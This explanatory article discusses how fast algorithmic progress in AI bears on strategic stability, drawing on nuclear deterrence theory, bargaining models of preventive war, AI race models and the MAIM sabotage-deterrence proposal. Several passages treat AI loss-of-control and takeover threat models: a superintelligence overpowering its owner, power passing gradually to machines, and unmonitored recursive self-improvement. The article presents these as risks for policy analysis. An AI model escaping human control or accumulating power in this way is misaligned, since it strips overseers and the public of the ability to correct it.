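# How Fast Progress in AI Algorithms Affects International Security

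## Algorithmic progress and strategic stability explained

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods of building and running AI systems, so that the same ability needs less computing power. It matters for international security because governments expect AI to add to their military and economic strength, and a better method can raise that strength quickly without a visible build-up. Researchers therefore ask whether fast algorithmic progress makes war, arms races and dangerous crises between states more likely. They usually judge this by strategic stability, a Cold War term for a situation in which rivals have little reason to strike first or to build up arms in a hurry.

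### What counts as an algorithmic improvement

*The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (Buchanan, 2020) summarizes modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computing power, or compute, refers to chips and the operations they perform. Data are the texts, images or game records that a system learns from. Algorithms are the procedures for using compute and data to produce a working system, and for running it afterwards.

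Researchers express the size of an algorithmic improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10,000 chips for three months to reach some score, and a new one needs 1,000 chips for the same period, the gain is ten. A developer that has fallen behind can use the new method to match others' earlier results with a tenth of the compute. A developer that already owns 10,000 chips can use them all with the new method and go further than anyone has gone, as if it had 100,000 chips and the old method. Researchers disagree about whether the gains favour leaders or followers, and much of the security argument depends on the answer.

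The best-known improvement in model design is the transformer, a neural network design published in 2017. It relates each word in a passage directly to the others instead of reading them strictly in sequence, which suits chips that do many calculations at once. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, attributes the field's move from narrow applications to general-purpose models to the transformer and the study of how performance grows with compute.

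Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error for a reward, is an improvement in training. In an early success around 2013, it produced networks that learned to play Atari video games from the raw screen image, without examples of human play, and in some cases played better than human experts. Developers now train language models in a similar way, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics.

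The third example concerns how trained models are used. Reasoning models, which appeared in autumn 2024, use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. Performance on many hard problems jumped at once, and some tasks that are impossible at low reasoning effort proved feasible at high effort. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures of AI ability and attributes it to reasoning models.

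The inputs are hard to separate in practice, because a good method is often valuable for making more compute worth buying. Pruet and colleagues recall that as late as 2006, specialists thought it very difficult to train a network with more than two hidden layers. Six years later, a team in Toronto trained one with eight and beat the best existing systems at recognising images. The team expected further gains simply from faster chips and more data.

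### Strategic stability and its two parts

In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that strategists took the word "stable" from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium is one that recovers from a disturbance. American planners were slow to apply this idea to nuclear weapons. It was not until 1957, twelve years into the nuclear age, that a government panel, the Gaither Committee, pointed out that a threat of retaliation deters nobody unless the retaliating force can survive an attack meant to destroy it. The American force of the time could not be relied on to survive such an attack.

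Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The number of weapons a country has is, on its own, a poor guide to this ability. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) remarks that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. He argues that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's power to strike back by going first. Submarines are valuable for retaliation because they are hard to find. Schelling therefore thought Americans should perhaps hope that there was no way to detect them, even though the US Navy was urgently looking for one.

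Why should vulnerability lead to war between states that would both rather have peace? Schelling's illustration is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. He then put the situation into numbers. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and a simultaneous attack 0. Suppose the rival will attack with probability *P* whatever happens, through error, irrationality or a motive one has misread. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *hP* on average and striking first is worth *h*(1 − *P*), so waiting is the better choice only while

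*P* < 1 − *h*.

With *h* at 0.5, peace holds as long as the chance of an unprovoked attack stays below one half. If a new technology makes surprise more rewarding and raises *h* to 0.9, a chance of just over one in ten is enough to make striking first the better choice. Neither side's aims have changed, but both can tolerate less doubt about the other. Schelling found that calculating players stay at peace until one of them crosses the threshold, and then both attack. The gradual spiral of mutual fear he had expected appears instead between nervous players, whose readiness to shoot rises with their fear.

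Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, divides the concept into crisis stability and arms-race stability. A crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a reason to enlarge or improve its forces out of fear that its opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a future crisis. Acton treats these as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them over months, or build more over years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, for example, moved existing missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had studied a first-strike plan.

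*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, criticizes the concept by pointing out that Schelling, in a 1961 memo for President Kennedy on the Berlin crisis, recommended using nuclear weapons to raise the level of risk and so force the Soviets to back down. That is hard to reconcile with a wish for stability. Other critics object that wars come from political disputes and rarely from the properties of weapons. Acton agrees about politics. He claims only that once a dispute has become severe, it is better if nobody feels a need to shoot first, and this more modest claim is the one worth applying to AI.

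The definition of strategic stability needs widening, since Acton's definitions concern only nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* uses the term for a balance in which war starts only if someone wants it. In a rivalry over AI, the "first strike" might be a cyberattack on a data centre, and the "forces" at risk might be a country's whole standing in technology.

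Even states that want nothing from each other can end up arming, because the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one, and if both built, each would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memo therefore favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither side might build, and it described the same kind of railway as defensive if Britain owned it and offensive if Russia did.

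Jervis argues that the security dilemma is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack and when preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. Technology affects both conditions.

Pruet and colleagues describe a simple case in which the speed of AI progress affects stability. One state leads in AI, and the other is permanently behind and must decide whether to attack the leader's AI programme or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker state has little to gain from attacking, because it can bear the consequences of waiting. If a small step in AI brings a decisive advantage almost at once, an attack may look like the lesser harm. Strategists call this a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The weaker state has to act on a guess about which situation it faces, and that guess may be wrong.

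### How algorithms differ from missiles

Unlike a missile, an algorithmic method can be passed on without its inventor losing it, and it can spread through a published paper, an engineer who changes jobs, or a stolen file. Secrecy slows this spread less than governments tend to hope. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got past the security of the American atomic bomb project. Ord infers that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under comparable security. Rivals may also discover a method independently. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication, and kept it secret, but outside researchers published the method years later.

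Algorithms are also hard to observe. Schelling could work out how many missiles an attacker would need because he could start from a count of each side's missiles, but there is no comparable count of algorithms. Pruet and colleagues warn that an advance made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to observe from outside. Outsiders can see the buildings and chips, so they can estimate a rival's compute, but that estimate doesn't show how well the rival uses it.

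AI also has both civilian and military uses. The same model can help design a drug or a weapon, and a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. AI therefore does badly on Jervis's test of whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Private firms do most of the work. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, not far short of the roughly $140 billion that the US Department of Defense was to spend on research, development and testing in 2025. A government that gave up frontier AI (the most capable systems) for the sake of peace would also give up much of its economic value. Hatz notes that scholars therefore tend to reject "arms race" as a name for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military applications.

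The difference between AI and missiles that matters most for stability is that a discovery can make existing chips more capable, whereas missile forces grow only as fast as factories can build them. By the OpenAI paper's rough estimate, the United States has more than five million chips devoted to AI. A method that doubled what each chip can do would have the same effect as adding another five million. A rival's estimate of American strength would immediately be out of date, and the rival might not know it.

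This contrast can be overstated. Missile guidance also improved out of view, and greater accuracy eventually made missiles in fixed silos vulnerable. An algorithm multiplies the compute its owner already has, so a state with few chips gains little in absolute terms from even a brilliant algorithm. Compute remains the part of the rivalry that outsiders can measure, which is one reason so many proposals for controlling AI begin with chips.

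### From nuclear risk to the pace of AI

The modern debate took shape around 2018 and began with nuclear weapons. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) drew on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had held the year before. The participants asked what AI might do to the nuclear balance by 2040, for example by tracking missile launchers or advising leaders in a crisis. The paper argues that a tracking system can be dangerous even if it doesn't work, as long as the other side believes it might. It set aside superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, as having little relevance to nuclear strategy, since it would save or destroy humanity in any case. Most participants in the last workshop doubted that arms control for AI itself was feasible or desirable, though a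 few in an earlier session thought that the small number of factories making advanced chips might allow some kind of control.

Governments were describing AI's strategic importance in broader terms than scholars were. *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) cites President Putin's declaration that the country that leads in AI will eventually rule the world, and mentions ambitious military plans in both China and the United States. In *Syllabus*, a reading list that grew out of a two-week course at Yale, Zwetsloot (2018) expected the intensity of competition to depend on how fast AI advanced, but almost none of the recommended works on strategic concepts mentioned AI. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, still focused mainly on the use of AI in nuclear forces in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), which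 also set out measures to reduce the danger.

The subject changed gradually. Buchanan, who joined the Biden administration in 2021, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he had arrived believing that AI was important to national security and that computing power was central to AI, but could not prove either. By late 2025 he thought both had proved true. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, which still concerned AI as a component.

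The open questions in OpenAI's paper, which is based on interviews with senior national security figures, include how far AI will accelerate military science and how the cost of training and running frontier systems will change. One interviewee, retired general Jack Shanahan, thought that AI "by itself" could become "a central driver of strategic stability". By 2026, laboratories had begun to look for signs that AI was speeding up their own research. This would be the first step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, notes that the report relied partly on internal monitoring for such acceleration.

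### Four views and the facts that divide them

There are four broad views of what fast algorithmic progress means for peace. The first is that racing endangers every state, including the winner, because haste leads states to neglect safety and each side's fear increases the other's. The second is that threats of sabotage can keep a balance, because any state seeking dominance through superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. The third, held by the America First Policy Institute in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* and by others, is that their own side should hold a lead and deny adversaries advanced AI and the means of making it. The fourth is that this is an ordinary rivalry over a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive slowly enough for states to adjust.

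These views rest partly on values, such as how far one trusts a single power with a large lead. They also rest on questions of fact:

- How fast do AI algorithms improve, and do the gains go mainly to those in front or to those catching up?
- How quickly do new capabilities spread, and how long does a lead last?
- Can AI find and destroy enough of a rival's nuclear forces to put retaliation in doubt?
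- Does AI in military decision-making make crises more likely to escalate?
- Does AI favour the attacker or the defender in computer security?
- Can states check that others are keeping an agreement when the thing they have agreed to limit may be an idea?

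## The case that a race makes every state less safe

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a crash programme, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of mental work. The argument for such a programme is that superintelligence would let its first owner dominate everyone else, and a rival might get there first, so a state must hurry. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these premises but argue that they are reasons not to race.

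### What a race has to assume

The case for racing rests on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence gives a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI's military value would have to increase suddenly, because if it grew gradually, other states could keep pace, or could see the advantage coming and interfere. The increase would also have to be large enough to defeat nuclear retaliation, since the United States could not impose its will on a state that can still destroy American cities. The second assumption is that governments understand that superintelligence would give this advantage and put their own survival first, since a government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

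The first danger is a preventive attack by the trailing state, which expects to lose its nuclear deterrent and therefore its independence. Katzke and Futerman describe a limited attack on the leader's data centres and chip factories, using computer sabotage, conventional weapons or possibly small nuclear ones. The attacker would hope that the leader would not answer with all-out nuclear war. The two authors cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

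Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid this danger and find a flaw in each. The rival might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then the leader had no one to race against. The leader might try to hide the project, but its enormous buildings, electricity use and many staff would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is close and the leader doesn't have the spare time it meant to use for safety. Espionage doesn't help, because the leader loses its lead if spies can steal the system, and the rival has only force left if they can't.

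The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it more harmful and more likely. A system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. The sudden leap that the advantage depends on would leave very little time to develop ways to control the system, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones.

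The third danger is domestic, because the few people in command of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments. That would make a coup far easier. A project run quickly and in secret would leave liberal democracy dependent on the goodwill of whoever ran it, even though Americans who favour a race usually say they want to protect that democracy from China.

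The fear of attack and the concentration of power follow almost directly from the idea of a decisive advantage. Loss of control also depends on technical facts, so someone who thinks powerful AI will be easy to control can discount that danger and still accept the rest of the argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the more ordinary danger that the state that starts the race may lose it. They also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

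### Why a sudden shift of power can start a war

Rational governments might fight over a project that isn't finished, even though war is wasteful and there is nearly always some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) attributes the failure to agree on such a division partly to what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but no higher authority will hold it to the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it understands its rival's intentions perfectly and doesn't expect an invasion.

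Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that the same condition applies to preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and wars over strategic territory. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting, so the speed of the shift matters as much as its size.

A small example shows why. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. Either can start a war, and the winner takes the whole prize for all the periods that remain. Let *p* be the declining state's chance of winning a war now, *p′* its chance in the next period, and *R* the number of periods left, including the present one. If it fights now, it can expect *pR*, less the cost of the war. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this period, which is 1. From the next period on, the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war,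 and that comes to *p′*(*R* − 1), again less the cost of a war. The cost appears on both sides and cancels, so the declining state accepts peace only if

1 − *p* ≥ (*R* − 1)(*p* − *p′*).

The left side is the most the rising state can add to the declining state's fair share today. The right side is what the declining state loses over the remaining periods by not fighting now.

Suppose the declining state's odds of winning are about to fall from 0.50 to 0.30 all at once. The left side is 0.5 and the right side is 9 × 0.2, or 1.8, so the declining state fights. In total, war is worth 5 to it and waiting is worth at most 3.7, before subtracting the damage from war. Now suppose the same fall is spread over five periods, at 0.04 a period. The right side is then only 0.36 at the start, so peace holds, and it continues to hold because fewer periods remain to fight over. To keep the peace, the rising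 state has to hand over 86 per cent of the prize in the first period, which is possible. In the sudden case it would have to hand over 230 per cent, which is impossible. Both cases end with the same balance of power, but the gradual one resembles a build-up of chips over several years, while the sudden one resembles a discovery that makes existing chips far more capable.

The example assumes that states value later periods as much as the present one, that the rising state makes the offers, and that war does the same damage whenever it comes. The second assumption means that a smaller shift in power is enough to cause war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Patient states then fight only if the shift is larger than about 0.11 when war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and no shift is large enough to make them fight when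 war would destroy half of it.

The losses from war also cancel out only while they are moderate. In the sudden case above, the declining state would do better to wait if it expected to lose as much from war as it would gain from holding the whole prize for four periods. An all-out nuclear war would be far worse than that. Under this theory, then, a state would launch a preventive attack on a nuclear power only if it believed it could keep the war small. The first danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore no greater than the chance that some government comes to believe this.

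*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. The decision to attack depends on what a government expects. States may not foresee a shift in power, especially if it comes from an algorithm that nobody outside the laboratory knows about. An unforeseen shift does not start a preventive war, because by the time the declining state notices, its odds have already fallen. But a false alarm is as dangerous as a true one, and the government does not need to be sure. In the example, a 28 per cent chance of the sudden fall is enough to make attack the better choice.

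Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that governments would act on such a fear. Policymakers tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless computing. They think this would change if AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They also quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such a slogan makes it harder for rivals to assume that the leader's aims are modest, even though it doesn't show that a government believes in superintelligence.

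The theory also suggests a remedy. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from limiting its own new strength, since this may spare it an attack. European powers did something similar when they compensated each other for gains in territory. In the example, the rising state would deliberately spread its gain over five periods. This is difficult with algorithms because, unlike a transfer of territory, a decision to leave a discovery unused is hard for a rival to see.

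### Why competitors cut safety

How much a race reduces safety depends on conditions that can be made exact in a simple model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster.

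A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, have both chosen safety level *s*, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth *s*, so this adds 0.01 × *s* to its expected value. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which subtracts 0.01 × ½. Cutting safety therefore benefits the team as long as *s* is above one half. Both teams end up at one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If both had kept to full safety, each would have had the same even chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

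The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals increase the danger, and less enmity between them reduces it. More surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and so does a leader that knows a competitor is close behind. Teams that know neither their own strength nor their rivals' have no such reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more rivals increase the danger. If capability counts for much more than risk-taking, and each team knows only its own strength, extra teams reduce the danger, because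 only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many others.

In this model, fast algorithmic progress has two opposing effects on the danger. It raises the danger by reducing the compute needed for a given ability, which lets more teams compete. It also lowers the danger, because frequent surprises leave teams unsure of where they stand. The model doesn't establish which effect is larger. It also leaves out the possibility of agreement, so its result about information is not an argument against inspections, whose purpose is to show each side that the other is keeping its word.

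Later work has relaxed some of these simplifications. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but do not race if it is high, so a danger that both recognise can restrain them. A slower pace is harder to sustain when the firms cannot see each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance had the opposite effect, and the results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly, so each has to judge whether the other is still holding back.

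*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in such contests. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a game against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Governments may behave differently from players in an experiment, but the pattern matches the 2013 model's prediction for teams that know they are weak.

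Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help them with their work, so slowing the frontier would slow safety research as well. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) answer that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so less safety work gets done at every level of ability. They add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when it finds such behaviour.

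Making AI do what its designers intend would address only one of the five catastrophic risks listed. The other four are misuse by whoever controls the system, preventive war, accumulating disruptions that end in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Their remedies are largely political, such as laws or a settlement that reassures the losing side, and there is a limit to how much better AI can speed them up.

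### Whether uncertainty restrains or provokes

*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that governments can foresee a decisive advantage. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about the consequences of advanced technology, assumes the opposite in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* but also favors cooperation. He argues that no state can be confident of winning. New algorithms keep reducing the need for compute, which makes forecasts based on hardware unreliable. AI systems are taking over more of AI research, which makes unexpected leaps more likely. States also don't know what their rivals know. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation discovered in 2023, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years without anyone noticing. Drexler thinks neither money nor intelligence work will remove these doubts.

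He considers confidence itself dangerous. If it became clear which side would win, the other might turn to desperate measures. He gives the example of a nuclear explosion high above the sea, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly harming people. The attacker might gamble that the other side would retaliate in kind.

Drexler finds the more distant future easier to predict than next year. Advanced AI should make it possible to write provably secure software, then to show a rival selected facts about a state's weapons without revealing the rest, and eventually to mass-produce defensive weapons. States could keep competing for now and turn to mutual defence later. In the meantime, they would give up little by working together on verification and safety standards.

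Fearon's other explanation of war poses a problem for this argument. States hide their strength, so each may overestimate its chances. In February 1904 Japan's chief of staff put the odds of beating Russia at even, provided Japan attacked at once, while Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan had better intelligence and had modernized its army more thoroughly than the Russians realized. It could not tell them this, because they would have dismissed it as a boast, and explaining its plan would have ruined the plan. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked. Drexler's argument assumes that uncertain leaders will allow for the possibility of losing, but Russia's leaders were also badly informed, and this made them more stubborn.

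Secret algorithms create the same difficulty, because a laboratory can't prove that it has an important method without revealing some of it. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason for a government not to stake its safety on winning the race, but it won't reliably keep governments cautious.

### Whether a state can afford to hold back

States may be unable to avoid a race even if it is bad for all of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman believe that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead. In a trust dilemma, a state does best to race if its rival races, but to hold back if its rival holds back, so two states that trust each other enough have no reason to cheat.

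Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in stages, starting with payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept and revising them as their argument proceeds. The table shows what one state gets in each outcome. Its last column, calculated from the other four, shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before the state does better by holding back too.

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races | Trust needed |
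|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman's payoffs | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the percentages are illustrations and that readers should rely only on the order of the payoffs. Showing that a two-sided race is terrible, as most warnings about racing do, doesn't change the second row, where a state still does better by racing alone than by cooperating. The decision changes only when winning alone looks worse or cooperation looks better.

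One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples makes the same point. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident of controlling it. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it abstains, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, since a 10 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent one. It would abstain only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too, whereas their payoff table requires only 11 per cent. The thresholds differ because the example counts a controlled American superintelligence as a full success, while the table rates it as hardly better than a race that both sides run. Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" therefore depends on persuading governments that even the winner would face a serious risk of war and of tyranny at home.

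If governments can be persuaded that a race makes them all less safe, cooperating may be fairly easy. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem, because they could simply talk. By the same reasoning, governments that talk but keep racing probably don't see their situation as a trust dilemma.

Many people doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share some of these doubts. Being one step ahead may give a state little power over a rival, and only a gap of many steps might be enough. Rivals could use sabotage to keep such a gap from forming, or close it by stealing the leading system, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think current security can't prevent. If a lead would not be decisive, states have less to gain from racing and less reason to launch a preventive attack.

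This objection narrows the scope of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* but does not refute it, because the argument addresses only those who believe in a decisive lead. It gives states little reason not to compete for ordinary economic and military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman described in 2024 as the prevailing American aim. Such competition might produce superintelligence even if no government decided to race for it.

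The hardest objection is that if one side holds back, it may only hand the lead to the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then either accept an American safety regime or be overthrown without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

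Their reply shows that racing is a gamble, but it doesn't show that abstaining is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, and they consider such certainty unrealistic. It is unclear whether China is racing at all, a state that races gives its rival a reason to join in, and a state that holds back can still try agreements or deterrence. It can also share what it learns about safety, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

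All of these authors count on states being able to check on one another, and fast algorithmic progress makes that harder. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be visible because it would need the very largest data centres, but they concede that better algorithms could reduce the scale required. Rendall and colleagues think it likely that algorithmic improvements will eventually allow superintelligence to be built on widely accessible hardware. An agreement that relied on watching large data centres would give states more time, but the faster algorithms improve, the less time it would give them.

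## The case that threats of sabotage can keep the balance

States that don't trust each other enough to hold back might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the major powers are already close to this situation. They expect any major power to sabotage a rival's AI project before it can produce dominance. Since every government can foresee this, none has much to gain from seeking dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

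### What would provoke an attack

The three authors agree with the critics of racing that a superintelligence project threatens other states whether or not its owner keeps control of it. They reject the voluntary halt those critics propose, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Like Katzke and Futerman, they also reject an American crash programme, since China would see it and respond before it was finished.

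*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring, above all, recursive self-improvement without human researchers, which it calls an intelligence recursion. Its example is a hypothetical AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A state that started six months before its rival would then have a lead equal to five years of progress at the earlier pace by the time the rival started.

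*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that such a lead becomes insurmountable the "dominance doctrine". The other two doctrines are that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and that AI will take over much human work without making any state supreme. Governments that expect dominance or loss of control have a reason to sabotage a rival, but those that hold the third view do not, so MAIM works only if governments take superintelligence seriously.

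Deterrence is the first of three parts of the strategy. The second is to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small pariah states, much as governments guard enriched uranium. Threats may not restrain such groups, so deterrence depends on their not having these chips and models. The third is to stay competitive, for example by making chips at home in case Taiwan's factories become unavailable.

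### Steps of escalation and how to limit them

The proposed steps begin with espionage, followed by covert sabotage that makes a rival's AI training fail or produce poor results. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities that may have nothing to do with AI. Each step gives the target a chance to back down before the next. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

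They want states to make these steps known in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would also put large data centres far from cities, and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. One day AI inspectors might check a facility and report only whether it complies, without revealing its code.

Hendrycks and colleagues' most unusual recommendation is that states should stay vulnerable to sabotage by agreeing not to fortify their data centres. This would resemble the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, because a state that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and the whole project would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Even a rumour of such work could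 cause alarm.

Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to have the strongest computer security. A government that can neither watch nor hack a rival's project may attack it with missiles instead, a danger Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see. Yet the second part of the strategy requires companies to keep their models from terrorists. Their security would therefore have to stop criminals but let in the best foreign intelligence services, which is a difficult standard to set and a strange one to ask a company to meet.

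### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The table mostly follows Wildeford and Delaney's factor-by-factor comparison of the two kinds of deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Can rivals see the forbidden act? | Yes, they can detect a missile launch | They can see large data centres, but not what runs inside |
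| Is there a clear line? | Yes, the use of a nuclear weapon | No, AI takes over research by degrees |
| Is the threat credible? | Largely | Doubtful for physical attacks on a nuclear power |
| Can the victim repair the damage? | No | Largely, given time |
| Does the power to retaliate survive? | Yes, if weapons are hidden or well protected | Unknown |

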